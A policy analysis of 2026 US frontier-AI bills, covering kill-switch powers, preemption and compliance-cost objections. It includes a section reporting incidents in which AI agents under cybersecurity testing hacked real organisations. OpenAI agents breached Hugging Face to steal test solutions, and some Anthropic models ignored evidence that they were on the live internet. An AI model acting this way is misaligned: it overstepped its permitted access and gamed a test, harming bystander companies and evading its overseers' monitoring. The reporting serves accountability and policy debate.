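Sponsors also leave out subjects that might lose them support. Zweifel-Keegan's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* lists several omissions from the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The draft did not mention discrimination by AI models, a subject that had become "anathema" to Republicans. It did not address the use of copyrighted work in training, although the White House wanted Congress to consider licensing. It also had no child-safety rules, but that was probably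 because a House committee was already considering them in other bills.

High thresholds reduce the number of opponents. A startup that a bill doesn't cover has less reason to lobby against it, and a member with many startups at home can support the bill without hurting them. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, for example, sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Solender reports that by September he and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses.

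These thresholds can also exempt a company that ought to be covered. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most demanding reviews for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned any revenue. He would require those reviews of any company that met either threshold. The bill also lets the government raise the computing threshold but not lower it. That reassures small firms, but King thinks it is a mistake, because better methods may let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

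People from five advocacy groups endorsed the Kill Switch Act in its sponsors' press release: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Some of the groups have visible ties to one party. ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The AI Policy Network's president, Mark Beall, praised Moran in June for leading "a new vanguard of AI policy in the Republican Party".

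The same people tend to endorse these bills. Beall and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, endorsed both of Moran's. This raises the suspicion that a few organizations or their funders have made a small movement look like a broad coalition. Endorsements don't show who funds the groups, but they do show that support extends beyond them. Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, all signed the September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and others that asked the Senate for binding safety standards. The groups also disagree in public about particular bills, as they did over the FRONTIER Act. That is some evidence against central direction, though organizations with the same donor can disagree too.

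Finally, sponsors present the rule as good for business. Beall says "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products sooner, enter riskier markets and win customers from competitors. The press release gives no evidence for this, and if the advantage were so large, developers would probably build the controls without a law. A supporter might answer that customers can't easily check whether a developer's shutdown system works, so a legal standard would make the developer's promise more believable.

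The argument has not persuaded everyone it was meant for. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, warned in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Johnson and the sponsors both say they want to protect innovation, so they disagree largely about how much the rules would cost.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

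The FRONTIER Act shows how sponsors narrow a bill. It began as a bargain between Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had supported a 2025 proposal that would have blocked most state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill with preemption before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Obernolte accepted substantial federal duties for developers in return for Trahan's agreement to broad preemption of state laws.

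They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Besides safety plans and audits for frontier developers, the 269-page, 45-section draft covered job losses, AI lessons in schools, sharing information about cyberattacks, fraud committed with AI, and cooperation with foreign governments. It would also have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

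Preemption drew most of the criticism, from both parties. Carson called it a "generational mistake", and Roll Call reported that ARI was running advertisements in Massachusetts aimed at Trahan. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". More than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Trahan replied that states would keep authority over how people use AI, including discrimination, deception and harm to consumers.

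Bullock doubted that courts would accept the distinction between regulating development and regulating use. A state law requiring companies that run chatbots to prevent certain conversations with children would appear to regulate use, but a court might decide that it really regulated development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock compared this with a Supreme Court case about California's ban on the sale of certain pork. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did that. He proposed that Congress override only the state rules that it was replacing with federal equivalents.

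The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union, who called the draft a "giveaway to the AI industry" at workers' expense. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said its rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The trade group NetChoice objected to the audits. The House Democrats' AI commission, which Lieu co-chairs, said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

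Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on July 23, the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The table compares the two versions, using the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan for the July bill.

| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier safety, workforce, cybersecurity, research and international cooperation | Frontier safety |
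| Who needs a licensed outside body to judge its safety measures | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| State rules displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |
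| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None listed |
| Emergency orders against a model | None | Yes, from the Commerce Department |

The sponsors removed some provisions that had support and kept some that had drawn objections. They cut the education and workforce provisions, which NetChoice had liked, and kept the audits, which it had disliked, although they limited the most intrusive reviews to the largest developers. The unions lost a title about workers and gained nothing obvious in return. Safety advocates lost the whistleblower protections, which Bullock had wanted the sponsors to strengthen.

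Committee jurisdiction may explain these cuts better than the objections do. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the bill as an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions". The bill went to two House committees, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. A bill that also dealt with labor statistics, fraud penalties and homeland security would probably have gone to several more, and each could have delayed it.

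The sponsors did respond to their critics on preemption. The new clause covers only the catastrophic-risk subjects that the bill regulates, much as Bullock had suggested. It does not affect state laws on child safety or on how companies and individuals use AI. The summary is ambiguous about existing safety laws, because it describes a ban on states imposing "new substantive obligations" but also lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets.

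The July bill covered fewer subjects than the June draft but added a new power. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no incident had occurred. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Because the bill would make this the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, Congress would have to reconcile it with the Kill Switch Act, which gives a similar power to Homeland Security.

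The changes won over several critics. Bullock had considered the June draft "net-negative as written", but called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the draft because of its preemption clause but now supported the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan's office chose which endorsements to publish, and most of those in its July release came from people who work on AI policy, not from the unions that had rejected the draft.

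Narrowing the bill did not immediately bring in more members of Congress. The same six representatives who had released the draft introduced the FRONTIER Act. Subramanyam compromised to get a bill that could "actually pass this Congress", and he accepted that it was "not perfect".

ARI still objected to the preemption clause because it would override state rules immediately, while the federal system of outside reviewers would take years to set up, and because the clause no longer had an expiry date. It also feared that loose drafting could extend the clause to state laws protecting patients and consumers. Trahan's later revision, which was before Congress in December, would not override stronger state laws.

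## Why companies as well as the public are said to be at risk

Some supporters of narrow rules argue that businesses need protection from AI accidents as much as the public does. Monique Bhargava, the lawyer who expects the Kill Switch Act to affect mainly developers, told TechTarget in August 2026 that one company's autonomous AI could put other companies at risk, which she called "a general security concern". She took the bill's bipartisan support as a sign that the dispute is not simply between industry and the public.

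If she is right, developers pay for a safety law, but it benefits the companies that their models might otherwise harm. The best evidence for her view is a series of incidents that developers disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while being tested on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, after working out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. According to OpenAI, the models were "hyperfocused" on the test and took solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew whose agents they were, described an intruder that spread through several groups of its internal servers over a weekend.

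The agents took fairly little. They gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and keys that Hugging Face's services use. According to the company's later technical report, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test. They also read some records about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models and datasets.

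During the cleanup, Hugging Face replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and advised users to change their access tokens. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered pieces of test code through its systems, and as a precaution staff rebuilt any system where they could not tell this code from real intrusion tools. Neither company's July account gives the cost of this work.

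The incident also affected other companies. OpenAI said that its models had used four accounts on four other online services, and that they only read information on two of them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents ran part of the operation from a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Hugging Face later amended its report to clarify that nobody had breached Modal's own platform. JFrog, a software firm, had to fix a previously unknown flaw that the agents had found in one of its products.

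Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine ones, and a group of related warnings revealed the agents. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own side but did not connect it with Hugging Face until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI realized only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

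Both companies then tightened their security. Hugging Face added controls on its servers and improved its alerts, so that a serious one now reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI imposed strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". By late August it was calling the breach a "warning shot" and pausing some training projects while it improved security, according to IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

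### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Six runs led to break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April.

In the most serious case, a Claude model obtained one company's credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, software a model put online ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

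Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed anything. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's own search also missed a batch of records containing a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic found that break-in in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that is investigating the incidents.

At first Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup. Because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, the models had internet access although they had been told in their instructions that they had none. A later investigation by Anthropic put more blame on the models. It found that they tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were sometimes willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

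Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. On August 5, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access (Reuters, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model had also changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

Willison's (2026) running collection of such cases, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, includes a similar OpenAI incident at Irregular and three involving Google's Gemini. The Gemini break-ins happened in May, and Google knew about them by July but confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper asked. Google said they did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that its target was a real company. Four of the largest developers therefore had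 incidents in tests run by the same contractor.

### Four ways a company can be hurt

All of these break-ins were direct, and a company can suffer one without buying or using any AI. In one of Anthropic's cases, the victim happened to share its name with a fictional company in the test. Nonprofits have had similar trouble. Willison quotes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as finding that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit one of its tools and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries.

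Anthropic says its models relied on basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords, so some of the victims could probably have protected themselves. But they may not be entirely responsible. Hugging Face's technical report, as quoted by Forlini, says that agents can test many more routes into a system than a human attacker and quickly replace those that fail. This makes ordinary weaknesses that a human might never have found more dangerous, so every company with systems online has to spend more on defense.

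A company can also suffer when a model it depends on fails or becomes unavailable. During the breach, Hugging Face's staff sent records of the intrusion to leading hosted models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready in advance.

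In that case the filters had a legitimate purpose, and Hugging Face had the skill to find an alternative. A smaller company that has built its customer service around one supplier's model might lack that skill. Anthropic's customers faced a similar problem in June, when it suspended two models after a federal order. The Kill Switch Act is meant to protect companies from rogue agents, but it would make such interruptions easier to impose and so could also make it riskier for companies to depend on a model.

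Liability is a third danger, mainly for companies that deploy AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its website's chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Bhargava says that some American states also refuse to let companies blame the AI, and she expects more to follow.

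Deciding which company should pay can be hard. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a developer's model on its own records, and the resulting assistant wrongly freezes hundreds of accounts. The fault could lie in the original model, the bank's data or the bank's supervision of the assistant. Bhargava says that a claimant would have to show direct causation, which means examining how all three interacted, and that this makes contracts important.

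A company's insurance may not cover such claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. If the bank's insurer adopts a broad version, the bank may have to pay the claims itself or buy separate cover. Because the exclusions are optional, their existence doesn't show how many companies have lost protection. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for corporate security chiefs, lists cyber insurance among the exposures that autonomous agents create and treats the liability questions as unresolved.

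The evidence for this third danger differs in kind from the evidence for intrusion. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, notes that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta break-ins all occurred during internal evaluations, not in customers' use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. The break-ins show that a developer's tests can hurt outsiders, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk to a bank that deploys a finished product.

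Finally, an accident at one company can turn customers and politicians against the whole industry. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that trust in frontier models "has been eroded" and that companies now give security more weight when choosing suppliers. Within days of Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter questioning whether the company's safeguards and containment were adequate. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on government websites, and the White House responded by directing AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

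This reaction hurts every developer if customers can't tell careful developers from careless ones. If they can, a careful developer might gain business from a competitor's accident. Moorhead's comments fit either outcome, since he describes both a general loss of trust and a new interest in comparing suppliers' security. He gives no sales figures, so it is hard to say how much business anyone has lost.

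More than 70 percent of companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a material AI risk to investors in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023, according to the Conference Board, a business research group. Damage to reputation was the most common concern. These disclosures are fairly weak evidence of actual danger, because lawyers tend to list any risk that shareholders might later sue over. But they show that concern about AI extends well beyond the companies that build it.

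### Why a developer might spend too little on safety

In economics, an externality is a cost that one party's choice imposes on others who had no say in it. For example, OpenAI decided how closely to watch its test, but Hugging Face had to rebuild a third of its infrastructure. Supporters of safety laws argue that developers will take too few precautions while others bear much of the damage.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer's models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. The developer would bear a fifth of any loss, through repairs, legal claims and lost customers, and other companies and the public would bear the rest. The table shows the average yearly loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

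| Who bears the loss | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Everyone else | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Society as a whole | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The safeguard costs $3 million and saves society $5 million on average, so it is worth having. But the developer itself would save only $1 million, so it won't buy the safeguard if it considers only its own finances. It would do so only if it bore at least 60 percent of the loss ($3 million of the $5 million).

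In principle, the others could pay the developer to install it. They would gain $4 million a year, and the developer needs only a little over $2 million to make the purchase worthwhile. But if that gain is spread evenly over 500 companies, each gets $8,000, which would hardly cover a lawyer's time, and each could wait for the others to pay. The companies would also have to know in advance that they were at risk, and a business whose name happens to match a fictional company's in a test has no way of knowing.

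A law requiring the safeguard would fix the problem in this example, but a small change in the numbers would reverse the result. If the safeguard cut the yearly chance only to 0.8 percent, it would save society $2 million and cost $3 million, a net loss of $1 million a year. The externality is a reason to suspect that developers will do too little, but it doesn't show that any particular duty is worth its cost.

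The real incidents only partly fit the theory. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have prevented its break-ins, or made them less likely, by checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring them as they ran. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been watching their models in real time. These precautions sound cheap for companies of this size, and Anthropic would probably have taken them for its own sake if it had foreseen the break-ins. Its failure looks more like an oversight than a decision to let others bear the risk.

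Embarrassment can lead a company to correct an oversight without a law. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of its review, before anyone outside had complained. Google's silence fits the theory better, because disclosing the Gemini break-ins would have hurt its reputation while much of the benefit would have gone to others, such as developers using the same contractor and companies that might become the next victims.

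### What contracts, lawsuits and insurance can do

People who doubt the need for a new law can reply that there are already ways to hold a careless developer accountable, the simplest being contracts. Bhargava says that some companies are asking AI vendors for the right to stop or restrict a system, because they can't unplug software that runs on someone else's computers. She adds that large companies do not always know when a vendor has turned on an AI feature. She advises companies to decide in advance when and how they would use a shutdown right, since using it carelessly could disable a technology they have paid for.

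A bank with such a clause could require its vendor to stop an assistant from issuing refunds as soon as something went wrong. This would limit the bank's own losses, but the same model would keep running for everyone else. A contract also protects only the companies that sign it, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

Contracts between developers and their suppliers might do more for outsiders. For example, all four developers could demand stricter controls from Irregular, and Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. But each developer would decide how much to demand, and would have the same reason as before to demand too little.

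Lawsuits can help a victim that has no contract with the developer. If courts made the developer in the example pay for the whole loss, it would buy the safeguard and save $5 million a year. No regulator would have to work out which safeguard was best, which is an advantage when the technology changes so quickly.

But victims can sue only if they know who harmed them. Hugging Face caught the intruder but did not know whose it was until OpenAI got in touch, and the two companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. If victims could trace only half of the losses to the developer, the safeguard would save the developer $2.5 million, so it would again decline to spend $3 million on it.

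A victim may also have trouble proving its case. Schneier compared the breach to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control in 1988 after its creator released it as an experiment. He asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove when a company did not know what its agents were doing. A civil negligence claim would avoid that problem, but a court would have to decide what precautions a reasonable developer takes, with little precedent to guide it. The liability clause in the proposed SAFE AI Act might remove some of this doubt if the bill passes.

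Some victims will not want to sue. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Once OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies worked together on the investigation, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a program that lets defenders use its models. That may have been the best outcome for both, but resolving an intrusion this way sets no precedent for later victims.

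A developer also cannot pay more than it has. If a company with $200 million in assets caused the $1 billion loss, its victims would recover at most a fifth of it, whatever a court ordered, so the company's incentive would be the same as in the original example. The largest developers could pay $1 billion, but most of them could not cover a disaster costing hundreds of billions.

Insurance could replace the risk of a rare, large loss with a yearly premium. To cover the whole $1 billion loss, an insurer would have to charge about $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it, before adding its own costs. The saving of about $5 million a year would exceed the cost of the safeguard. An insurer might also insist on inspecting a developer's tests before providing coverage.

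However, liability insurance covers only what the developer legally owes. If the developer owes a fifth of the loss, the safeguard lowers its premium by just $1 million, so the developer still has no reason to buy the safeguard. Hugging Face's own insurance might pay for a cleanup, but this would not make OpenAI more careful unless the insurer sued OpenAI. Insurers also base their prices on past claims, and there have been few of this kind. A flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once, which may help explain why insurers want the option of excluding AI.

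Contracts, lawsuits and insurance should work fairly well for frequent, moderate losses with an obvious cause, such as an assistant that issues wrong refunds. They work worst for rare, enormous losses that fall on strangers. This favors narrow safety laws over broad ones, because the narrow laws are meant to prevent those rare, enormous losses.

### How far the incidents were from a catastrophe

None of the break-ins came close to the harm thresholds in the laws. Even the Kill Switch Act's threshold, which is lower than California's, is 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The developers reported no deaths or injuries, and the losses they described were mostly data, credentials and staff time.

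Some other cases were even smaller. In July the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during its own tests, and some of the agents targeted real people and organizations. In the report Willison quotes, the institute says the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm. The actions Anthropic disclosed in October included a useless tip to a police department about a homicide. Willison also quotes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website.

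Supporters of the laws can answer that the damage was small mainly because of what the agents were looking for, which at Hugging Face was the answers to a test. Agents with the same access and a more harmful goal might have corrupted models that thousands of other companies download. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Forlini that the agents had been fairly cautious, because whenever they sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Nobody had designed that caution as a safeguard, so it would be unwise to count on it in another model.

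A skeptic can point out that several of the break-ins depended on errors in test setups, which developers now have strong reasons to fix. A billion-dollar loss would also require much more than access to a database. The agents would have to keep causing damage on a large scale without being stopped.

The record so far is too short to decide between these views or to establish the 1 percent used in the example. About ten break-ins have happened without a catastrophe, which is likely whether one in a hundred leads to disaster or one in ten thousand does. The break-ins are better evidence for duties that apply before anyone is hurt, such as reporting a loss of control, because the victims often had no other way of finding out about them.

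## The objection that compliance costs too much

Duties that apply before anyone is hurt cost money every year, even if no accident happens. Trade groups have raised this objection to frontier AI bills in California, New York, Illinois and Tennessee. They mostly object to particular duties, many of which legislators have since dropped or softened, so an objection to one version of a bill may not apply to the next.

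### What the objectors said about each bill

In May 2026, the trade association NetChoice made one of the most detailed cases for this objection in testimony against Illinois SB 315. NetChoice (2026) called the bill's yearly outside audit an "impossible compliance burden". It said there were no certified auditors and no accepted standards for judging the safety of a frontier model, yet a developer could owe up to $3 million for failing to comply. It asked legislators to remove the audits, or at least to commission a study of whether anyone could carry them out.

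This complaint is serious, and California legislators had the same worry about auditors in 2025. But developers will need to find auditors anyway, because the White House has told them to do so by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. There is still no agreed standard, so the first audits may vary widely in what they check.

A month earlier, NetChoice (2026) had opposed Tennessee's SB 2171, calling it a set of "vague, costly mandates" whose burdens would "fall hardest on startups and small businesses". The bill also covered chatbot providers, so it was broader than a narrow safety law.

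The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces two objections to a July 2025 draft of California's SB 53. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. It said the safety plans would require an "impractical level of detailed planning and documentation", much of it about speculative misuse, and that the bill could push AI development out of the state or abroad. It also criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold. That criticism fits the earlier SB 1047 better, because the SB 53 draft defined a large developer by the number of computing operations, not their cost.

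The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. They warned that developers would face "substantial compliance costs and technical and legal challenges" if they had to assess and prevent harm from models that others had modified.

New York's RAISE Act met similar resistance after the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025), Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged Governor Hochul to veto it. Chamber of Progress compared the bill to "an eviction notice" for the state's AI startups. The bill's author, Alex Bores, said the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was calling legislators to build opposition. Critics argued that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and might therefore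 stop releasing models that anyone can use for free.

The cost objection to the AI Kill Switch Act is so far mainly a prediction. Monique Bhargava told TechTarget that she expected some opposition because shutdown functions are "costly and burdensome" to build and existing systems may not have them. She was not opposing the bill herself and hesitated to call the likely opposition significant. Roll Call and Politico quoted no company or trade group against the bill when they reported its introduction.

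The bill's early critics had other concerns. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, attacked the power it would give the government. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, wrote that kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, on what, and when. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, gives Paul's reasons as the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, not the expense to companies.

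### How the duties create costs

The objectors describe five kinds of cost, which come from different duties.

| Claimed cost | Duties that cause it | Who raised it, and about what |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs that weigh most on small firms | Safety plans, audits, shutdown capability | NetChoice on Illinois SB 315 |
| Delayed releases | Reports, tests or approval before release | Chamber of Progress on California SB 53 |
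| Legal uncertainty | Definitions of risks and incidents, bans on "unreasonable" risk | NetChoice on Illinois SB 315, California Chamber of Commerce on SB 53 |
| Duplication across states | Plans and incident reports under several laws | NetChoice on state AI laws in general |
| Staff moved to paperwork | Documentation, audits, incident reports | Chamber of Progress on California SB 53 |

A fixed cost hardly changes with the size of the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety plan, reports and an audit cost $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion, 1 percent for one earning $500 million, and 25 percent for one earning $20 million. Objectors talk so much about startups because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, although the smallest company in this example would fall below the revenue thresholds and be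 exempt from most of these duties.

How much a law delays releases depends on who controls the timing. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report by the day it releases a model. A late report can delay the release, but the developer can start writing early. The California coalition wanted developers to rely on the model cards they already publish, which describe a model and its test results. An approval requirement like the one in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act could cause much longer delays, because the developer would have to wait for the government. A yearly audit doesn't have to delay a release.

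Vague terms make companies pay for legal advice and may lead them to avoid things the law allows. The May text of the Illinois bill barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". NetChoice asked whether a 0.1 percent chance would be reasonable, or 0.01 percent. It also asked whether "meaningful human oversight" meant that a person had to review every decision or every tenth one. The question about risk mostly affects laws that forbid a release, since a developer that only has to explain its decision doesn't need to guess what a court would consider unreasonable. The question about oversight also applies to California's SB 53, which uses much the same phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk.

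The coalition also found SB 53's deadlines and penalties unclear. A company might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days, and the draft prohibited materially false statements about risk even if the company didn't intend to deceive. Lawmakers could fix both problems fairly easily by letting developers update their reports and by protecting honest mistakes.

On duplication, NetChoice, which was supporting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws at the time, cited more than 1,000 state AI regulations introduced in 2025 and predicted "a compliance nightmare for small businesses and little tech". The figure is a poor measure of the cost of frontier safety laws because it includes proposals on every AI subject. Bhargava says most AI bills never pass, and a large developer has only three state frontier safety laws to track. The developer could meet all three ordinary reporting deadlines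 by always reporting within New York's 72 hours, though it might then have to report before it understood what had happened.

A single federal law could remove this duplication only if it displaced state laws. Representative Trahan's office said the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have "federalized" the three states' frontier laws, according to Roll Call. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in November Lieu asked industry whether it wanted the federal government or 50 states to regulate AI. However, Lieu would reject a bill that prevented states from going further, so under his approach companies could still face state duties on top of the federal ones.

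The claim about staff involves some double counting. If an engineer spends a month documenting tests, that month's salary is already part of the fixed cost. The loss is larger only if the company can't hire someone else to do the work, which is plausible for specialists in AI safety because there are few of them. NetChoice says that each dollar spent on compliance is "not spent on advancing AI capabilities and safety research". But some compliance work is safety work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

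The California coalition argued that a developer might keep using an outdated safeguard because its published plan committed it to that method. SB 53 reduces this problem by letting developers change their plans if they explain why.

Publication can also create security risks. The coalition compared publishing a detailed account of how a developer protects its model weights to a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. The July draft already allowed developers to redact details to protect security or trade secrets, but they would have had to describe what they removed and why. Chamber of Progress thought even this could reveal too much.

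### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a demanding bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and a year later passed one that mostly requires disclosure. The table includes the July 2025 draft, with the amendments proposed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, because it still contained several duties that legislators later removed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, July 2025 draft as amended | SB 53 as signed |
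|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 operations, with $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Developer discloses whether it has one | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Developer explains its decision | Developer publishes a report |
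| Outside audit | Required | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Who can change the law's scope | A new Board of Frontier Models | The Attorney General | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Scaled to the seriousness of the violation | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also dropped the customer checks that SB 1047 would have required of cluster operators, and it lowered the maximum penalty. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first offense could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing, the least expensive kind the bill covered. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

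The signed act gave the California coalition several things it had asked for. The coalition had objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was covered, and under the final act only the legislature can change the definitions. It had also complained that the draft treated a model's ability to "assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability, although ordinary software can do the same. The final definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The act also excludes publicly available information, as the coalition wanted.

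The incident reporting rules also became lighter. The July draft required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, and the committee wanted them to also report the first time a model reached one of their own danger thresholds. The signed act requires developers to report stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, and does not require them to report reaching a threshold. This spares developers some paperwork, but the state may not learn of a theft until the thief has used the model to hurt someone.

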